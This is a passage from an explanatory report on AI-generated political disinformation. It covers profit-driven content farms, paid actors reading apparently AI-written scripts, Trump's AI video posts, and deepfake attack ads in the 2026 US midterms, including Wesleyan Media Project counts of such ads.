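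The researchers identified "a number of" accounts that appeared to support Reform UK and that created and shared large amounts of AI-generated disinformation, including impersonations of Starmer and of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan. They don't say how many there were or claim that the party ran them. An account's apparent politics is also weak evidence of who owns it, since the Sri Lankan pages ISD described posted praise for a prominent Reform sympathiser. PoliticsHome and ISD later found Facebook groups that supported Rupert Lowe's party, Restore Britain, and whose administrators appeared to be in Asia. Some had tens of thousands of members before the administrators renamed them and used them to sell streaming sticks and tech support.

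Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues think at least some of the partisan material probably came from teams working for money, and cite the BBC's investigation in support. They also noticed that many fake Starmer announcements, of fines for late-night heating or limits on flights, followed almost the same template. The dataset doesn't show whether one group made them all or several copied a format that worked.

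### Real actors, artificial scripts

A US business has made political outrage videos for profit without using AI-generated people. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, an investigation for the news site Semafor, traced a network of YouTube channels to Caleb Chan, a recent University of Chicago graduate, and his company Virelox. The channels' hosts, including William, Omar and Victoria Foster, seemed to be unconnected members of the public with strong views about Democrats. One of William's videos, "Mayor Mamdani Panics as Taylor Swift Triggers a $2.3 Billion Celebrity Exodus", had more than 474,000 views. The network had well over 45 million views in total.

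William, an actor who had appeared in commercials, told Semafor that he was paid to read the scripts but didn't know who was paying him. He said he had got the work through a broker, Casgains, which is Chan's other business. Virelox had advertised for hosts at $26 a video. Semafor also found an internal dashboard, with the Casgains name on it, that tracked the channels and labelled them "anti-Dem". Most of the videos covered real events but had exaggerated or false titles. According to one title, New York Mayor Zohran Mamdani was panicking over hotel closures, but nobody in the video said so.

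The evidence that AI wrote the scripts is good but indirect. Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, found hosts on seven channels using the line "here's the part that should stop you cold". A detection tool rated the descriptions on one William video as entirely AI-generated, and Chan had boasted online that his system relied heavily on AI. Human writers working from a template could also have reused the line, and Chan says he employs more than 50 scriptwriters, editors, researchers and hosts.

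These videos are camera recordings of real actors who said the words themselves, so they are neither AI-generated video in the sense used here nor deepfakes. YouTube's notice for "altered or synthetic content" therefore did not apply to anything in the picture, and Riddance suspects that the operators hired actors for that reason. A detector that finds no synthetic face in these videos is working correctly, although TNW claims that a real face defeats every synthetic-media detector the platforms have built.

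The actors still compete for the same viewers as synthetic presenters. Semafor had already reported on YouTube channels where AI narrators and avatars described California's supposed collapse, with false stories about car factories and shops closing. A $26 actor can read the same script as an avatar, and YouTube shares advertising revenue from the views either way. Chan's audience would also have suited Sooriyapura, since the dashboard showed that 85 percent of Victoria Foster's viewers were American and 80 percent were over 55.

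Some channels made similar videos for left-leaning viewers. A host called Felmon posted videos with titles such as "Trump COLLAPSES as Doctors EXPOSE His DEMENTIA Signs" before he switched to criticising Democrats on another channel. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found two channels with deepfakes in which Jack Smith, the former special counsel who prosecuted Donald Trump, warns that Trump's allies face legal ruin. Those videos had more than a million views. They were part of a wider genre of fake courtroom and police bodycam footage, in which Indicator counted 24 channels with over 1.7 billion views in total. Some of the channels used YouTube's label for synthetic content, while others used it inconsistently or not at all.

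Older methods, such as adding a false voiceover to real footage, also draw large audiences. In *Rage-baiting YouTube videos falsely claim to expose police for arresting FBI agents*, an earlier article for Indicator, Chen (2025) used YouTube's data service to find roughly 1,900 videos on this theme and identified 55 false or misleading ones that had drawn hundreds of millions of views in total. In one with over seven million views, the narrator says police arrested an FBI agent, who then humbles them. The footage is real, but the man was a paramedic whom officers had mistaken for a fugitive in 2019.

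### How views become money

To be paid by a platform, a creator must first be accepted into its payment scheme. Meta introduced its Content Monetisation tool in October 2024 and offers it to a limited number of creators who follow its rules. An established page is useful because it already has followers, which may be why ISD found older pages abruptly changing subject. One had represented a Mexican church before it started posting anti-migrant AI images.

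The maker then needs the recommendation system to show the clip to strangers. Platforms sell advertising, so they promote posts that keep people watching, sharing and commenting. A clip that makes people angry does this well even when half the comments call it fake, because the system counts those comments as engagement too. In his training videos, Sooriyapura taught that political subjects have the best chance of going viral quickly.

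Meta pays creators for videos, photos and text posts according to engagement, views and plays. Under its rules, inflammatory content about immigration may earn less or nothing, but ISD found that Meta enforces this rule poorly. YouTube gives creators a share of advertising revenue. Neither company pays a fixed price per view, because the value of the advertising depends on who is watching and where.

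Finally, the maker repeats the process. Most uploads fail, and nobody can reliably predict which will succeed, so it makes sense to produce many cheap ones and copy whatever works. In April, Chan wrote that he had more than 106 YouTube accounts running and wanted 300 by May. Using many accounts also limits the damage when a platform removes some of them.

If William received the $26 fee for the Taylor Swift video, its 474,000 views would have covered that at about 5.5 cents per thousand views. At an assumed rate of $1 per thousand, the video would have earned $474, enough to pay the hosts of 18 videos even if the other 17 attracted no viewers. Editing and other staff would add to the costs.

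Tani estimates that a small company with this kind of traffic could make tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. Riddance counted the 45 million views from the spring to about the end of August, which is about nine million a month over roughly five months. At the same assumed rate of $1 per thousand views, that would bring in $9,000 a month. To make $100,000 a month, the channels would have needed about $11 per thousand views. Advertisers pay more for American audiences, but the upper end of Tani's estimate looks high unless the network had many more views than Riddance counted.

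Published figures for Facebook are no more reliable. An earlier Futurism article repeated a YouTuber's claim that people could earn $3 to $10 per 1,000 likes under a previous bonus scheme. At that rate, the picture of soldiers at Dover would have earned between $369 and $1,230.

Some makers also earn money elsewhere. In *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (2026), Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues found 340 Facebook pages, mostly run from Vietnam, that sent readers to websites full of invented news and advertising. Of the 5,894 posts they examined on pages aimed at Canadians, 54 percent were false or unsupported. Other makers sell advice. Tang and Wikström, of Queensland University of Technology, interviewed a man who made more than $5,500 from TikTok in one month and also charged for access to a group where he shared his best prompts and headlines.

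### What the platforms removed, and why

Most of the known removals came after outsiders had identified the channels. YouTube terminated 20 channels within about a day of Tani's article, including all 13 named in the article, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026). It had removed 13 channels after Chen's investigation. Indicator also attributes six bans and four demonetisations, in which a channel stays up but loses its income, to a February 2026 story, apparently the one on courtroom fakes. In January YouTube took down 16 large AI channels with 4.7 billion lifetime views that the video-software company Kapwing had listed two months earlier, according to The Express Tribune's *YouTube deletes 4.7 billion views worth of AI spam videos* (2026).

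YouTube removed Chan's channels under its spam rules and did not rule on whether the videos were true. Spam rules are easier to apply because moderators can recognise a network of near-identical channels without judging their claims, but a false video from one sincere person may stay up. Politicians have another remedy when a video uses their face. The office of Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, says that since January it has worked with YouTube's likeness-protection programme to identify more than 700 accounts, which YouTube then removed. The programme does not cover videos in which an actor only talks about Newsom.

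Removing channels reduces income, but a network can withstand many removals. Chan claimed on X that he had lost 95 percent of his channels in January. He said he was creating an average of two new ones a day, and by the summer his hosts were reaching millions of people.

### What is known about motive

The evidence for a purely commercial motive is strongest in Pakistan and Sri Lanka. The man behind Britain Today said he did the work to make a living, and his religious accounts make it very hard to believe that he shared the views he was spreading. He also claimed not to have understood the videos, but there is only his word for this. Sooriyapura taught politics as a profitable niche, and some of the pages in his network occasionally posted in favour of immigration, which a committed campaigner would be unlikely to do. Some makers of the other accounts the BBC found admitted they were doing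 it for the money, but that doesn't establish the motives of the rest.

Chan's motive is less clear. Semafor concluded that he had noticed anti-Democratic content doing well and made more of it. The "anti-Dem" label on the dashboard fits that explanation, but it would also fit a political project. Felmon's change of sides is weak evidence that Chan is indifferent to politics, because the actor reappeared on a channel that Chan says he had nothing to do with. People close to Newsom had suspected a foreign government, and Riddance had at first suspected a political organisation. Semafor found neither, and Chan says he takes no money from campaigns or political clients.

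After the story came out, Chan described his output on X as "detailed exposés of hypocritical socialists like Mamdani". He may well mean it, since he could both dislike Mamdani and want the advertising revenue. But he wrote this the same week YouTube removed the channels as spam, when he had good reason to prefer being known as a partisan rather than a spammer.

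## AI videos posted by President Trump and by his opponents

If the president of the United States reposts a clip, its maker can reach millions of people in one evening without the network of channels that Caleb Chan needed. In July 2025 Donald Trump posted a video on Truth Social, his own social network, that showed FBI agents handcuffing Barack Obama in the Oval Office. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, noticed that the AI footage carried the watermark of a TikTok account with around 8,000 followers, while Trump had 10.5 million.

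In *The AI president*, an analysis for PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) counted 36 posts involving AI on Trump's Truth Social account between his inauguration in January 2025 and late October. Of these, 21 glorified him or his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and three made a point about policy. The count includes still images and some reposts from other accounts. For some of the other posts, it was unclear who had made the image or video.

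### The medbed segment

PetaPixel's *President Trump Deletes AI-Generated News Report About 'Medbeds'* (2025) reports that on 27 September 2025 Trump posted a video styled as a Fox News segment. In it, an AI version of his daughter-in-law Lara Trump, who hosts a show on the channel, announces a new healthcare system, and an AI version of Trump promises every American a "medbed card". Medbeds are imaginary beds that supposedly cure any disease. Followers of QAnon, a conspiracy movement that emerged in 2017, believe the government has been hiding them. Liptak and O'Sullivan's *Trump shares apparent AI video promoting 'medbed' conspiracy theory* (2025), published by CNN, reports that the segment never aired on Fox.

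Trump soon deleted the post. When a reporter later asked what he had been trying to communicate, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said he likes to share memes and repost things he sees. The Daily Beast, an outlet hostile to Trump, also quoted her as saying that he "has the right to do that" because it is his social media, and that his openness is refreshing. She didn't say whether he had thought the video was real.

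The clip would have been an odd joke, because it has no target and exaggerates only the medicine. DW's *Donald Trump and the "MedBed" myth* (2025) found mistakes that a careful viewer could spot, such as a doctor's fused fingers and lip movements that didn't match Lara Trump's words. It also found copies on X after the deletion. Many users there wondered why Trump was promoting medbeds, while others shared supposed pictures of the beds and accounts of their healing effects. Liptak and O'Sullivan noted that some QAnon followers had long expected Trump to release the technology, so the clip had an audience inclined to believe it, though nobody has measured how many people did.

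### The jet and the Obama video

Trump posted the video of himself dumping sludge from a fighter jet on 18 October 2025, the day of the "No Kings" protests against his presidency. According to Axios' *Trump posts fake video in "KING TRUMP" jet* (2025), the video carried the watermark of another account, @XERIAS_X. The White House didn't immediately respond when Axios asked for an explanation, but one of its accounts, Rapid Response 47, had reposted the video with laughing emojis. On 20 October the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the president was "using satire to make a point".

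Friendly and hostile outlets agreed that the video was not real but differed over whether it was funny. Axios called it fake in its headline, and the conservative Washington Examiner's *Trump posts AI video of himself showering protesters with brown liquid* called it AI. The Examiner wrote that Trump meant to troll people who consider him a monarch, and that the Department of Transportation, which posted a cartoon of Democratic leaders as Disney princesses, "got in on the fun". Axios quoted a protest organiser who took the video as a sign that Trump was angry. The singer Kenny Loggins objected to the use of his song "Danger Zone", and the White House replied with a line from the film *Top Gun*, according to the Associated Press' *White House responds to Kenny Loggins' demand it stop using 'Danger Zone'* (2025).

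The same X user, Xerias, claimed to have made a video that caused Trump far more trouble, according to ARY News' *White House removes racist video depicting Obama as apes*. On the night of 5 February 2026, a 62-second video appeared on Trump's account. Almost all of it alleged tampering with voting machines in the 2020 election, but near the end the faces of Barack and Michelle Obama appeared on the bodies of two apes. Barrow and Boak (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Trump's racist post about Obamas is deleted after bipartisan backlash* that Leavitt first described the scene as part of "an internet meme video" based on *The Lion King* and told reporters to stop the "fake outrage". By noon the next day the post was gone, and the White House said a staffer had posted it by mistake. That evening Trump refused to apologise, saying "I didn't make a mistake", according to Michigan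 Public's *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas* (2026).

### Explosions on Kharg Island

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire in April didn't permanently end the fighting, and on 30 August US forces struck rocket launchers on Larak, an Iranian island in the Strait of Hormuz. Hours later Trump posted a video of huge explosions with the caption "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!! President DJT". Kharg is about 660 km west of Larak and handled 90 percent of Iran's oil exports before the war.

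The caption on Trump's video didn't mention AI. Stewart and Lawder, reporting for Reuters, ran the clip through detection software, which rated it as most likely synthetic. The United States could still have been bombing Kharg, since a president can illustrate a real strike with a fake video. They wrote that it was unclear whether the post was a threat or referred to an attack under way, and that there was still no evidence of an attack several hours later. An unnamed US official then told Reuters that American forces had not targeted Kharg, according to Asia Times (2026). By Monday evening, Hafezi and Lawder (2026) were reporting in *Trump vows to hit Iran hard after first exchanges of fire* that Trump had posted two AI-generated videos and that no such attack had taken place.

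Vice President JD Vance told reporters that Trump was "sending a message" and likes to vary his social media posts a little. Lead Stories' *Trump DID Make Post On Truth Social About Kharg Island* (2026) also includes Vance's claim that Trump would be the first to say he doesn't announce military action on social media. None of these reports mentions a deletion.

Critics had other explanations. *That's AI* (2026), on the television news trade blog FTVLive, quoted a commentator who accused Trump of trying to pass off fake explosions to Americans as real. Walker wrote in *Trump Shares AI Video* (2026), on the left-wing site Truthout, that it wasn't clear whether Trump himself believed the video. The Asia Times article, from the progressive outlet Common Dreams, suggested he might have confused Kharg with Larak. Raw Story's *Impeachment calls as Trump froths at AI video of Kharg Island* (2026)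 led with demands for his removal.

Vance's account has some support, because Trump had used AI war scenes to taunt Iran before. In May he posted a five-second clip of a US warship destroying an Iranian aircraft with a laser, according to The Asia Business Daily. That clip looked like science fiction, but the Kharg video showed ordinary explosions with a present-tense caption, and he posted it on a night when American forces had attacked an Iranian island. Even if Trump meant it as a threat, readers could not tell that from the post.

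### Videos aimed at Trump and other Republicans

The closest Democratic equivalents to the jet video are two videos from Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, that openly ridicule the Trump administration. TheWrap's *Gavin Newsom Joins Trump AI Meme War With Videos About JD Vance* describes a deepfake that his office posted in the autumn of 2025, in which Vance hosts a programme called "A History of Couches". The title refers to a false story that Vance's memoir describes him having sex with a couch. In December Newsom released a video of Trump, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the White House adviser Stephen Miller weeping in handcuffs. According to MEAWW's *Gavin Newsom releases AI video showing Trump and senior officials in restraints*, he was responding to a White House clip of real deportation arrests.

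A video of Vance from September 2026 is more ambiguous. Vance had appeared by video link at a summit run by the *All-In* podcast, where a host asked what message he had for voters before the midterm elections. He listed tax cuts and immigration policy, then asked them to "give us another chance". According to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026), the TikTok account @goodguy.ai posted a fake video on 20 September at 3:15 pm. In it, a synthetic Vance also asks for a second chance, but instead of listing achievements he admits that "things are bad" and complains about expensive gas and a "stupid war in Iran".

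The TikTok post had an "AI-generated" label. Less than five hours later, @keithedwards, a liberal account on X, posted the video with the caption "this has 2 million likes on TikTok", which did not identify the video as fake. A couch inside a heart hangs behind Vance's head, but only viewers who know the joke would recognize it as a clue. Lead Stories does not report a correction by @keithedwards or give evidence of how many viewers were fooled. The number of likes doesn't measure this, because people also like videos they know are jokes.

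Other anti-Trump clips reached new viewers in a similar way. In July 2026 a satire account on YouTube posted a deepfake of Trump fighting sleep at the White House Correspondents' Dinner, with a "Made with AI" notice. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Video, Screenshot Show Trump Asleep At White House Correspondents' Dinner*, found people sharing still images from it. A still loses the notice and the absurd movements that made the video recognisable as a joke. On 31 May an X user posted a less playful clip, an AI video of Trump's name coming off the Kennedy Center in Washington, and called it his "ultimate humiliation". It had more than 725,000 views, according to PolitiFact (2026). A judge had ordered the name's removal two days earlier, but Associated Press photographs from 1 June showed it still on the building.

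Few of these cases divide neatly along party lines. In May a fake video showed Byron Donalds, the leading Republican candidate for governor of Florida, saying that members of Congress should be free to trade on inside information so that he could buy a Bentley. Tuquero (2026) traced it to an X account with 21 followers in *Altered video of Byron Donalds arguing for insider trading in Congress*. Chris Nelson, a conservative activist, shared it within minutes. Heidi Campbell, a Democratic state senator in Tennessee, also shared it, but her post was unavailable by the next day. When PolitiFact told Nelson what it had found, he replied that the video "looks real to me" and fitted Donalds's beliefs. But Donalds says he supports barring members from initiating trades while letting their brokers trade for them.

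In February 2026 ZDF, a German public broadcaster, ran an AI clip of children clinging to their mother as officers from ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, arrest her. The clip had a visible Sora watermark. *Flood of AI-generated ICE videos risks undermining trust in real footage* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that ZDF apologised and recalled its US correspondent. This was a much fuller response than Fox's editor's note. Many other AI clips show ICE agents losing, with teachers chasing them or New York police arresting them. Carrasco, the debunker who confronted a maker of food-stamp clips, thinks most of these come from accounts that want engagement. He told the Associated Press that opponents of ICE might be watching them as "fan fiction", or hoping that they were real.

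### The defence that it was a joke

Politicians use this defence because it is often true. The video of Trump flying a jet over Times Square was obviously fake, and there is no sign that anyone believed it. But open ridicule can still mislead people. Riley Moore, a Republican congressman from West Virginia, reposted an AI-generated clip of Tim Walz, the Democratic governor of Minnesota, dancing on an escalator in an obscene anti-Trump T-shirt. Moore seemed to think it was real and imagined calling the police, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Rep Gets Worked Up Over AI Post of Fake Tim Walz*, though he may have been playing along.

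The defence is weaker when a joke contains a factual claim. On 29 September 2025 Trump posted a deepfake of the two Democratic leaders in Congress, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer. It showed Jeffries in a sombrero and Schumer saying that giving "illegal aliens" free healthcare would win their votes. Although the sombrero is obviously a joke, Republicans were seriously claiming that Democrats had caused the government shutdown to get such healthcare, which PolitiFact rated false. A viewer who knows that Schumer never said those words can still believe the claim. The video was Trump's most shared AI post of the year up to late October, with 19,400 reshares.

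The White House defended the Obama video as a meme, but hardly any critics had complained that viewers would mistake it for real footage. They objected that it was racist, which would be true even if every viewer recognised it as a meme. The White House dropped the defence within hours.

Katherine Ognyanova, a communication professor at Rutgers University, told PolitiFact that such videos make a splash and, if anyone asks, the president can say they were a joke. Trump gave that defense for an AI image of himself as pope, asking whether critics "can't take a joke" and also saying he had nothing to do with it. In January 2026 the White House posted an arrest photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong, altered to show her sobbing. An official responded to the criticism with "The memes will continue." In *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026), David Rand of Cornell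 University said that calling the image a meme was presumably meant to shield the White House from criticism for posting manipulated media.

Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, defended the posts to Huamani. He said people who spend a lot of time online recognise a meme at once, while their grandparents may think it looks real and ask the family about it. He saw a fierce reaction as a benefit because it spreads the post.

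In 2024 Newsom vowed to outlaw clips like one in which Kamala Harris, then a presidential candidate, seems to call herself the "ultimate diversity hire". According to CalMatters, its maker said it was a parody, and Elon Musk shared it on X. A year later Newsom's office was posting deepfakes of Vance. Newsom could fairly argue that nobody will mistake "A History of Couches" for a campaign message, and Trump's allies can say the same about the jet video.

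### Why an office-holder's post is different

Because Trump posted the video of the Kharg explosions, news agencies had to report it immediately, before anyone knew whether it showed a real attack. If an anonymous page had posted it, fact-checkers would have debunked it and few newspapers would have noticed. An early Reuters story, *Trump says Iran's Kharg is being 'blown to smithereens'* (2026), put his claim in the headline with a warning that he gave no details. The first sentence disclosed that the video was AI-generated, but readers who saw only the headline would have missed this. Reuters could hardly have ignored the post, since Trump uses the same account to impose import taxes and threaten military action, as Barrow and Boak point out. They also asked the White House how it vets posts and how the public can know when Trump himself is posting, and got no immediate answer.

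When an AI video is attributed to a politician's account, fact-checkers also have to check whether the politician really posted it. Lead Stories confirmed that Trump had posted the Kharg video, and Payne (2026), in *Trump DID Post 'Dr. Trump And His TDS Patients' Video*, confirmed that he had posted an AI sketch on Instagram. When the Obama video appeared, Tim Scott, the Senate's only Black Republican, wrote that he was "praying it was fake".

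Platforms have long been reluctant to moderate politicians. Removing a leader's post hides it from voters who may want to judge it, and invites government retaliation or accusations of bias. In 2019 Facebook announced that it would not send politicians' posts to its outside fact-checkers. That September Trump shared a tweet in which a comedian wrongly dated genuine footage of the Democratic congresswoman Ilhan Omar dancing to the anniversary of the 9/11 attacks. The comedian deleted the tweet, and Twitter told the Associated Press (2019) that it had taken no action itself. Twitter and Facebook suspended Trump in January 2021, after his supporters stormed the Capitol, but both later let him back.

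Truth Social is Trump's own network, so other companies can act only on the copies that reach X, Instagram or YouTube. None of the coverage of his AI videos reports that a platform removed or labelled one. He or his staff deleted the medbed and Obama videos from his account, the Obama video only after Republican senators, including Scott and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, had condemned the post.

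## AI ads in the 2026 midterms, from the Texas Senate race to the national count

Trump can reach millions of people for free on Truth Social, but most candidates have to pay for an audience. During the 2026 midterm campaign, some candidates, and many groups supporting candidates, began paying to show AI-generated video. These ads are easier to study than reuploaded clips because they usually name their sponsors, and tracking companies estimate how much each one cost to run. The best-documented target was James Talarico, a Democratic state representative who won the US Senate seat in Texas in November.

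### The synthetic Talarico

On 11 March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's campaign arm for Senate races, released an online ad nearly a minute and a half long. In it, an AI-generated James Talarico reads out posts that Talarico wrote on social media years earlier. The Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) quotes the committee calling these "extreme statements" about transgender people, Christianity and the border. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes the opening, in which the AI Talarico beams in front of a Texas flag and calls radicalised white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat in the country. A voice whispers "white men", and the AI Talarico adds "So true. So true." The real Talarico never recorded the posts or made the approving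 asides. The words "AI-generated" appear in small, faint type in the lower right-hand corner.

The NRSC had already turned other Democrats' online posts into deepfakes. According to a CNN story carried by the Californian television station KEYT, this was its first with a lifelike fake candidate talking for so long. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that the face and voice were "very good". He noticed a slight mismatch between the sound and picture, but he called the video "hyper-realistic" and didn't think most people would immediately know it was fake. He also questioned whether such small text was enough for people scrolling through a feed, according to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico*. None of these reports mentions anyone testing the ad on voters.

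Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, said Democrats were "panicking after seeing and hearing James Talarico's own words". Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, said his opponents were making deepfakes "to mislead Texans". In Common Dreams' *'This Should Be Illegal'* (2026), the co-president of Public Citizen, a liberal consumer advocacy group, said voters had no realistic way of knowing that such videos were fake. That overstates the case against this ad, which had a faint label.

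Rodriguez was right that the posts were genuine. Campaigns have always quoted their opponents, and few people would have objected if the committee had shown screenshots or hired an actor to read them. But nobody saw or heard Talarico say these things. The NRSC chose his smile and tone of voice, and wrote the asides that made him sound pleased with himself. Combining real quotations with a misleading performance also makes the ad awkward to correct, because a fact-checker who looks up the quotations will find that he wrote them.

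In June, Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, posted six AI-generated ads mocking Talarico over several days. Tuquero (2026) examined them for PolitiFact. In one, Talarico wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" about "girls dosed with hormones 'til they grow mustaches". In another, he is a dishevelled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary". In a third, he sweeps the ground beside a border fence and rolls out an "Everybody is welcome" mat while tattooed men with guns cheer.

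These ads make claims about Talarico's policies, as Trump's sombrero video did about Democrats and healthcare, and some of the claims are wrong, even if viewers hardly need a label to know that he didn't film a musical number about hormones. The song has him in favour of "changing the gender of all your offspring", although he had said in an interview on 8 June that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. The border ad uses only half of his remark that the border should be like a front porch, with a giant welcome mat "and a lock on the door". His critics, including his Republican opponent Ken Paxton, had often left out the lock.

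Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, suggested in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that people may still feel worse about a public figure after recognising that a video is synthetic. If so, the *Sound of Music* ad could hurt Talarico even among viewers who can tell it is fake.

By 22 June, Facebook had shown the six ads about 1.4 million times, and most of them were still on the group's X profile. A Texas law against political deepfakes applies only in the 30 days before an election, so it did not cover ads in June. Citizens for Sanity didn't answer PolitiFact's questions. Ennis accused Paxton and "special interests in DC" of distorting Talarico's likeness with AI, but Citizens for Sanity published the ads, and Tuquero does not report any involvement by Paxton's campaign.

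### Dancing senators, invented quotations and a crowd

Paxton, the state's attorney general, had used AI against a fellow Republican, Senator John Cornyn, in their primary campaign. In January, he posted a video of Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman who was also running for the Senate. The narrator says they are opponents in public but "perfectly in step" in private. The Texas Tribune (2026), which reviewed five months of candidates' ads on Facebook and YouTube, found that the video looked like animation, with unnatural movements and faceless people in the background. A small disclaimer at the end described the AI content as satire. Cornyn's campaign replied with an AI-generated Paxton driving a convertible with two women, "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2", a reference to allegations of infidelity against him.

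Cornyn also posted a video portraying another rival, Congressman Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog". The Tribune considered it more sophisticated than the other ads, and it had no disclaimer. Two detection tools put the probability of AI at 99 percent. The reporters warned that such tools make mistakes, but they also saw blurred signs and an oddly folded American flag. The cartoonish dance video did have a disclaimer, so viewers who relied on disclaimers to spot fakes were more likely to be misled by the more realistic video.

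In Kentucky, AI ads showed Republican congressman Thomas Massie in a fictional "throuple" with the progressive Democrats Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar. The Donut (2026), a newsletter, attributes the ads to Republican primary candidates without naming any. An outside group may have paid for them, since such groups accounted for 77 percent of ad spending in the last two weeks of the race. AI ads also targeted Massie's opponent, Ed Gallrein, according to a Louisville Public Media report that Tuquero cites.

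Other ads invented quotations. Mike Collins, a Republican congressman seeking to run against Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, made a deepfake in which Ossoff says he has just voted to keep the government shut down. The fake Ossoff says he doesn't know whether the shutdown hurts farmers because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram". Collins's spokesperson told Reuters that the campaign would be "at the forefront" of tactics for getting past the news media. Ossoff's campaign told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would not use deepfakes to put words in opponents' mouths.

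In Virginia, the Loudoun County Republican committee inserted AI-generated clips of Governor Abigail Spanberger into footage of one of her real speeches. Viewers who remembered the speech would have had some reason to trust the inserted clips, but lines such as "commie socialist Marxism" make it easier to guess that they are fake.

Democrats also used AI, though seldom to fake an opponent's speech. In December 2025 Crockett shared a cartoon from a parody channel, Diaper Diplomacy, in which she is a baby accusing a baby Trump of rigging Texas elections. The channel's version carried YouTube's label for altered or synthetic content. A more serious case is her own ad of 8 February, which ends with Crockett among dozens of supporters. Google's chatbot Gemini identified that image as made with Google's AI. The Tribune found blurred faces in the crowd but couldn't confirm that they were synthetic.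 Crockett's campaign replied that the ad had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft" but didn't say whether the crowd was generated. A generated crowd can make a candidate look more popular than she is, which is a milder deception than a fake quotation but harder to notice.

*Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a largely AI-generated ad from Josh Gottheimer's 2025 campaign for governor of New Jersey, in which the Democratic congressman boxes with Trump. Reuters found in March 2026 that the Democrats' national committees had not followed the NRSC's example. *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that by late October, Democrats were largely avoiding fabricated attack videos, betting that voters would hold them against the candidates who used them.

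### How the Wesleyan Media Project counts AI ads

The only systematic count of AI ads in this coverage comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks American political advertising. It began publishing a running total in May 2026.

An ad can get onto the list in three ways. Its sponsor may include a disclaimer that mentions AI. A news outlet or the tracking company AdImpact may report that it contains AI material. Or the project's coders, who watch political ads for other research, may flag something that looks synthetic, and the rest of the team must then confirm it. The researchers look for deepfakes and other AI visuals. For each ad, they take AdImpact's estimate of how much the sponsor spent to show it on broadcast television, streaming television or online.

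| Date of count | Ads | Estimated spending | Pro-Republican share of ads | Pro-Democratic share of ads | Ads with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The first row comes from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) and the second from its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Greenwood (2026) reported the October figures in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, written for the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections. The remaining ads came from independent candidates or from groups whose position doesn't fit either party.

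The researchers describe all of these totals as undercounts. No federal law requires sponsors to disclose AI, and many uses leave no obvious trace. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said his team could catch blatant deepfakes, such as a Maine ad in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate for governor on the back while he holds a pile of cash. It would miss subtler material, such as synthetic voiceovers or generated street scenes, which can easily pass for real. The count also covers only ads, so it leaves out videos that politicians simply post, like Trump's jet clip.

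The spending total includes the full cost of showing any ad that AI "generated or enhanced," even if AI made only one shot, and neither the May nor the September release has a separate total for deepfakes. The $137 million is too low as a measure of spending on all ads that used AI, but it could be too high as a measure of spending on deepfakes like the NRSC's video of Talarico. It is also a small share of all election ad spending. In May, the AI ads on the list accounted for about one percent of the nearly $2 billion that advertisers had spent on congressional and governors' races. Senate advertisers alone spent almost $500 million between 8 and 27 September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026).

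The growth from 33 ads to 164 partly reflects a more thorough search. When the May count came out, the project's coders had only just started flagging AI and had not yet caught up with the ads already on air. Some of the 131 ads added over the summer were probably running before June. But 20 of the first 33 had premiered since the beginning of April, so sponsors were also making more of them.

The change in method also affects the disclaimer figures. A search for disclaimers finds only ads that have them, so a list that depends heavily on such a search overstates how common disclosure is. Once coders began finding unlabelled ads by eye, the labelled share was likely to fall even if no sponsor changed its behaviour. The drop from 48 percent to 31 percent therefore doesn't prove that campaigns became less open between May and September.

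The later drop is harder to explain this way, because the coders were already at work by September. The percentages correspond to roughly 51 labelled ads in September and 59 in October. If the project kept all its earlier entries, only eight or nine of the 56 new ads had a disclaimer. In the September count, unlabelled ads made up 69 percent of the ads but 78 percent of the spending, or about $550,000 per unlabelled ad and $350,000 per labelled one.

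### Why most of the ads were Republican

By October, Republican-affiliated sponsors accounted for 88 percent of the estimated spending on AI-assisted political ads, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). Their general advantage in money doesn't explain this, because pro-Republican advertisers accounted for only 58 percent of spending on Senate races between 28 September and 11 October, with $267 million to pro-Democratic advertisers' $196 million.

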